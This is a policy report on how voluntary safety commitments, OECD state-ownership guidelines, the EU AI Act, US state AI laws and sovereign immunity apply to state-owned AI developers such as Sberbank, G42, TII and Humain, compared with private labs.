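Signing a voluntary safety commitment lets outsiders hold a developer to it. TII missed a deadline it had publicly accepted, so METR and SaferAI could list it among the developers that had not kept their commitments. Sberbank can't be listed this way because it made no commitments. Signing may also help staff, since a safety officer who asks for six more weeks of testing can cite a document the chief executive signed.

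The risks also cross borders, so an agreement that covers only American and European companies does nothing about a dangerous open-weight model from Moscow. Governments excluded by their rivals may write weaker rules of their own, and the Chinese AI Safety Commitments already lack a promise to stop. Talks between rivals are possible. The Ditchley Foundation helped convene a discussion with Chinese participants before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

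The main objection is that developers get credit for signing before anyone has checked their behaviour. When the Seoul commitments came out, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the participation of Mistral, TII and a Chinese company as a good sign for international governance. By early 2026, all three were among the six signatories that had published nothing.

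The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, made a similar complaint about private developers. It found in February 2025 that most Seoul signatories had not fully kept their promises, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Its statement warned against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep. A state-owned developer that signs could also benefit its government, because a foreign official deciding whether to approve a chip sale might take the signature as evidence of good intentions.

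Later texts have done little to answer this objection. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and the declaration sets no common limits on risk. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it.

The objection supports changing how developers sign more than it supports excluding state-owned ones. Organisers could list a developer as a signatory only after it had published its framework, and remove it if it missed a promised test. That rule would have kept TII, Mistral and Zhipu off the Seoul list. For a state-owned developer, the organisers could also ask for the owner's signature and an evaluator the owner doesn't control.

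G42 might accept outside evaluation, since it has already given Microsoft audit rights. China Mobile would probably refuse a foreign evaluator but might accept the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sanctions make it hard for Sberbank to hire anyone abroad, but if it ever signed a safety commitment, foreign researchers could download GigaChat and check whether it complies.

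## Ownership standards and foreign laws that could bind state-owned developers

A safety pledge binds the developer that signs it, but not the government that owns the developer. International standards cover how governments should behave as owners. These standards fit the problem well, but there is no sign that Russia, China, the UAE or Saudi Arabia has adopted them. Foreign laws can apply to a developer regardless of who owns it, but their strictest duties mostly concern models trained with more computing power than state-owned developers seem to have used.

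### What the OECD expects of a state owner

The main international standard is the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024), which defines a state-owned enterprise by control as well as by share ownership. Managers of state firms may not face the threats of takeover and bankruptcy that put pressure on private managers. The OECD wants governments to make up for this, so that a state-owned company is at least as accountable to the public as a listed company should be to its shareholders.

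The guidelines are for companies of every kind. The right-hand column below applies them to an AI developer.

| OECD guideline | A matching rule for an AI developer |
| --- | --- |
| The state separates ownership from regulation | The ministry that owns the developer has no power over the agency that tests its models |
| The state publishes each company's mandate | The owner publishes its launch targets and how much risk it will accept |
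| The state discloses which decisions it may give instructions on | A published rule sets out who may override a safety halt |
| The board appoints and removes the chief executive | The board can dismiss a chief executive who ignores a halt |
| Independent directors sit on the board and its committees | Directors without ties to the state or the managers run the safety committee |
| An independent auditor checks the accounts every year | An outside evaluator checks every year that the developer ran the tests it promised |
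| The company discloses state support and foreseeable risks | The developer reports its subsidies and cheap computing power, and how close each model came to its thresholds |

The rule on overriding a halt would probably make the most difference. The OECD expects a government to set broad goals and leave operating decisions to the company. It also expects accurate records of communications between the two. If a minister phoned a chief executive to demand a launch despite a bad test, the minister would then be breaking a published rule, and there would be a record of the call.

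A ban on interference, though, would also stop a minister from delaying a dangerous model. A one-way rule would avoid this. The owner could halt a release at any time, but only the safety committee could lift a halt it had imposed. The government would keep its ability to act quickly, which is one of the best arguments for state ownership.

The OECD defines an independent director more strictly than Sberbank did. Its definition excludes civil servants, other public officials and anyone whose ties to the state could impair their judgement. The OECD also says that politicians who can materially influence a company's operating conditions should not sit on its board, and that it is good practice for the chair to be independent. By these standards, neither the Saudi prime minister nor the UAE's national security adviser should chair an AI developer. A government that wants its own expertise on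 the board could appoint a specialist from its health ministry, since the OECD accepts civil servants as directors if the state chooses them on merit.

State ownership could be an advantage in deciding how much risk is acceptable. The OECD says an owner should set "risk tolerance levels", and a government has a better claim than a company's shareholders to decide what dangers its citizens should face. Private developers have mostly avoided the question, as SaferAI's scores showed.

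The OECD also holds that audits by a state's own auditors do not replace an independent audit. If AI developers followed the same principle, a government laboratory could test a state-owned developer's model, but an independent tester would have to test it too. Employees who see wrongdoing should have confidential access to an independent board member, so that a tester could report a skipped test without going through the managers who skipped it.

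### Which countries have adopted the guidelines

The guidelines aren't legally binding. According to the OECD, countries that adhere to them make a political commitment and should do their best to carry them out. All 38 OECD members fall under them:

- **Europe:** Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom;
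- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and the United States;
- **Asia-Pacific and the Middle East:** Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

Other countries can adhere after a review. Ukraine did so on 1 April 2026 after five years of work (Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine, *Ukraine Adheres to the OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance*, 2026). A country can adhere without complying fully. The OECD (2026) still found "persistent implementation gaps" in how Ukraine governs its state firms.

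A 2024 OECD page lists China and Saudi Arabia as regular invitees to the working party that oversees the guidelines, and names China's SASAC and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund as the bodies in charge of state ownership. Russia and the UAE don't appear on the page. Attending doesn't oblige a country to follow the guidelines, but SASAC and the fund almost certainly know about them. Saudi Arabia has a practical reason to follow them, since Humain hopes to list in New York and foreign investors would want to know when the crown prince can overrule its managers.

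The United States adheres to the guidelines, so they would generally apply if it nationalised OpenAI for the long term. A 5% stake without special rights wouldn't make OpenAI a state-owned enterprise.

### How the developers compare

The table below includes OpenAI and Anthropic so that the state-owned developers face the same questions as private ones.

| Developer | Who is in charge | The board | Public safety framework | Outside check on safety |
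| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sberbank | Russian government; the finance minister was chairman from 2020 | Members undisclosed since 2024 | None found | None found |
| China Mobile, China Telecom | SASAC and the Communist Party | Can't appoint or assess senior managers | None found; both signed the Chinese commitments | None found |
| G42 | The UAE's national security adviser, as chairman | Seven named directors, none clearly independent | Yes | Yearly review promised, none found |
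| TII | An Abu Dhabi government council | Unclear | None by early 2026 | None found |
| Humain | The Saudi prime minister, as chairman | Unclear | None by the end of 2025 | None found |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation with a special share | The foundation controls most appointments | Yes | Auditor promised by 31 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Largely its founders, through special shares | Founders and employees can together overrule its trust | Yes | Auditor promised by 31 December 2026 |

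G42 discloses more than the other state-owned developers, although its chairman is the kind of official the OECD would keep off the board. "None found" does not mean that none exists, especially for Sberbank, which has a reason to hide what it does.

In a report on integrity in state firms, the OECD finds that stock-market listings and private shareholders tend to raise standards of governance. Of the 126 state-owned enterprises among the world's 500 largest companies, 91 are unlisted. Sberbank is listed and private investors own almost half of it, but outsiders can't name its directors, apparently because sanctions outweighed the usual effect of listing and private ownership.

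### The European Union's AI Act

Foreign laws can apply without the owner's consent. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act's definition of a provider, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, includes a "public authority, agency or other body" and covers models that the provider gives away. TII therefore isn't exempt just because it is a government institute or because Falcon is free.

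Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties depend on how much computation was used to train its model. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The safety duties are much heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is capable enough. Providers of systemic-risk models must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

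A common rough estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. The table shows how many tokens some models would need to cross each threshold, with the one in California's law in the last column.

| Model | Parameters in use at once | 10²³ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
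| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 36 billion | 0.46 trillion | 46 trillion | 463 trillion |
| K2 Horizon | 23 billion | 0.72 trillion | 72 trillion | 725 trillion |
| JT-4.1 Flash | 21 billion | 0.79 trillion | 79 trillion | 794 trillion |
| Falcon-H1R 7B | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 238 trillion | 2,381 trillion |

Developers of large open-weight models have often reported training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. On that basis, all four models probably count as general-purpose, but none clearly reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra comes closest, and any training after the first stage would count towards its total training compute.

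The Act also requires less of providers whose open-weight models fall below the systemic-risk threshold. They need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but don't have to write most of the technical documentation. Sberbank could currently comply for such a model without testing whether it helps people make weapons.

Whether a model is on the EU market can be harder to establish. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules can apply even if a company only uses a model internally, if the model is essential to a service it sells to others. China Mobile could therefore have duties for a private model that ran a service for European customers. According to PPC Land, a developer also stays responsible for a model that another company builds into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. The MIT licence on Sberbank's November 2025 models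 has no such exclusion, so Sberbank could be the responsible provider if a German company built a product on one of them. A developer could avoid this responsibility by adding an exclusion to its licence, but people in Europe could still download the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and order the provider to withdraw a model.

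A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it releases a model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Open-weight models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The representative serves as a contact for the Commission, but European sanctions could make it hard for Sberbank to hire a representative.

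In 2018 the Commission imposed binding obligations on Gazprom, a gas company majority-owned by the Russian state, over its sales in central and eastern Europe. Gazprom had European customers it couldn't easily replace, but Sberbank's AI business has no comparable market to lose, so the threat of exclusion would put less pressure on it.

For a state-owned developer that does want European customers, the Act could fix a weakness of the Seoul commitments, which is that the developer might show its safety framework only to its owner. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies with the Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to send its framework to the EU's AI Office.

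### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1m for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law takes effect on the same day and will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, the check that state-owned developers most obviously lack.

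These laws apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters, but a state can enforce them only if the developer has some connection to the state, such as customers there. California's full duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. New York uses the same revenue threshold, and the Illinois audits also apply to large frontier developers.

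State-owned developers would easily meet the revenue threshold. Sberbank's profit alone was about $22bn in 2025. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so Humain's total could include the banks and telephone networks that the Public Investment Fund controls. A young private company with the same sales but no wealthy parent company might fall below the threshold. TII could argue that a government institute doesn't have revenue in this sense, or that it isn't a "person" covered by the law.

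The computing test excludes these models instead. To meet it, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra would have to be trained on more than ten times as much data as developers usually report, and the other models on even more. So none of the three laws is likely to cover these models today. The laws could cover a much larger successor if its developer did business in the state.

Even then, a fine of $1m would be trivial for Sberbank, which earned that much profit about every 24 minutes in 2025. It would be just as trivial for Anthropic, which had revenue of $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026.

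### Sovereign immunity

A state-owned company can invoke sovereign immunity, a defence that private companies don't have. Under this principle, courts in one country generally can't hear a lawsuit against the government of another. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends this protection to companies in which a foreign state directly owns most of the shares. The Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that shares the state holds through another company don't count.

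This test is narrower than the OECD's, which is based on control. China Mobile's parent group could qualify, while its AI subsidiary might not. State control of G42 seems to come mainly from its chairman, so it would probably have to show that it acts as an organ of the state. Humain's position would depend on whether a court treated the Public Investment Fund as part of the Saudi state or as a separate body.

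The most important exception to sovereign immunity is for commercial activity. Judges decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the state or its company did, not its reasons. In 1992 the US Supreme Court let bondholders sue Argentina over delayed payments, even though Argentina had issued the bonds to stabilise its currency, because private companies issue bonds too.

Suppose a foreign government directly owns 80% of an AI developer, and a hospital in Chicago pays the developer for a system that manages its records. The system deletes them, and the hospital sues for $20m. The case would go through four steps:

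1. The state directly owns most of the shares, so the developer starts with immunity.
2. Selling software is something private companies do, so the activity is commercial. It makes no difference that the government set up the developer to achieve technological independence.
3. The developer sold the system in the United States and the harm happened there, so the case has the necessary American connection. The exception applies and the court can hear the lawsuit.
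4. If the hospital wins, it still has to collect. A court may let it seize some of the developer's commercial property in the United States. If the developer has none, the hospital may have to ask a court in the owner's country to enforce the judgment.

Immunity is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seems for a company that sells AI abroad. Many European courts also distinguish commercial activities from acts of government, though the details vary. The fourth step is often harder than the other three, but it would be just as hard against a private developer with no American assets.

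Under the OECD's guidelines, governments also shouldn't protect the companies they own from lawsuits, and people who sue those companies shouldn't have to fear retaliation. A state-owned developer could follow the guidelines by waiving its immunity in its contracts, and foreign customers could demand that waiver before they buy.

### Why open-weight models are hard to regulate

The hospital's case becomes much weaker if the developer never sold it anything. Suppose the developer publishes a model's weights for free, and a criminal in another country downloads them, trains away the safeguards and uses the model to break into the hospital's network. The developer could argue that a free release isn't commercial, though a court might reject that because private companies also release free models to attract users. But the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act requires a "direct effect" in the United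 States when the developer acted abroad, and the criminal's decision comes between the release and the harm. The hospital would also have to prove which model the criminal used.

Regulators also have difficulty enforcing their decisions. The European Commission can check whether a company that runs a model on its own servers has stopped serving European customers, but an order to withdraw a model doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. A developer without European sales, offices or bank accounts could ignore a fine.

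Regulators could instead put pressure on companies that host or use the model. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face has offices and customers in Western countries and no sovereign immunity, so a government could require it to ask for test results before it hosts a large model. Regulators could also set requirements for companies that build products on the model. If a German bank had to show that a model had passed certain tests before using it, Sberbank or TII would have a commercial reason to provide the results. Such rules would encourage testing before release, when it can do the most good, although criminals would ignore them.

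### Whether private developers' boards are any better

It can seem unfair to judge state-owned developers by rules that private ones don't follow either. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, compares the corporate structures of three private developers that say they want to benefit humanity. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI began as a non-profit and has become a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to combine profit with a social purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a trust to protect its mission.

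Lévesque concludes that the differences have mattered little, because all three companies "move to the beat of the market" when money and mission conflict. They do so because AI is expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26bn in the first nine months of 2026 despite its large revenue, and a company that depends on investors can't easily disappoint them. A state-owned developer with a generous owner faces less of this pressure, although it may face pressure from a minister instead.

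A board's legal powers may be worth little if the people who supply the money or do the work refuse to accept its decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, using the power that the OECD wants boards to have. Altman returned within days, because most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. At Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement.

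Financial interests probably don't always prevail. Anthropic risked government business when it resisted the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, although its stand may have appealed to other customers and its staff. Three American companies that compete for the same investors can't show how well a mission-driven structure would work under less financial pressure.

The weakness of private boards is a good reason to also ask private developers for a published rule on who can override a safety halt, independent directors on the safety committee and a yearly outside check. The OECD's standards remain just as useful for state-owned developers. If Anthropic's board fails, an American regulator or court that its shareholders don't control can still step in. Humain lacks this separation between owners and outside authorities, because its chairman leads the government.
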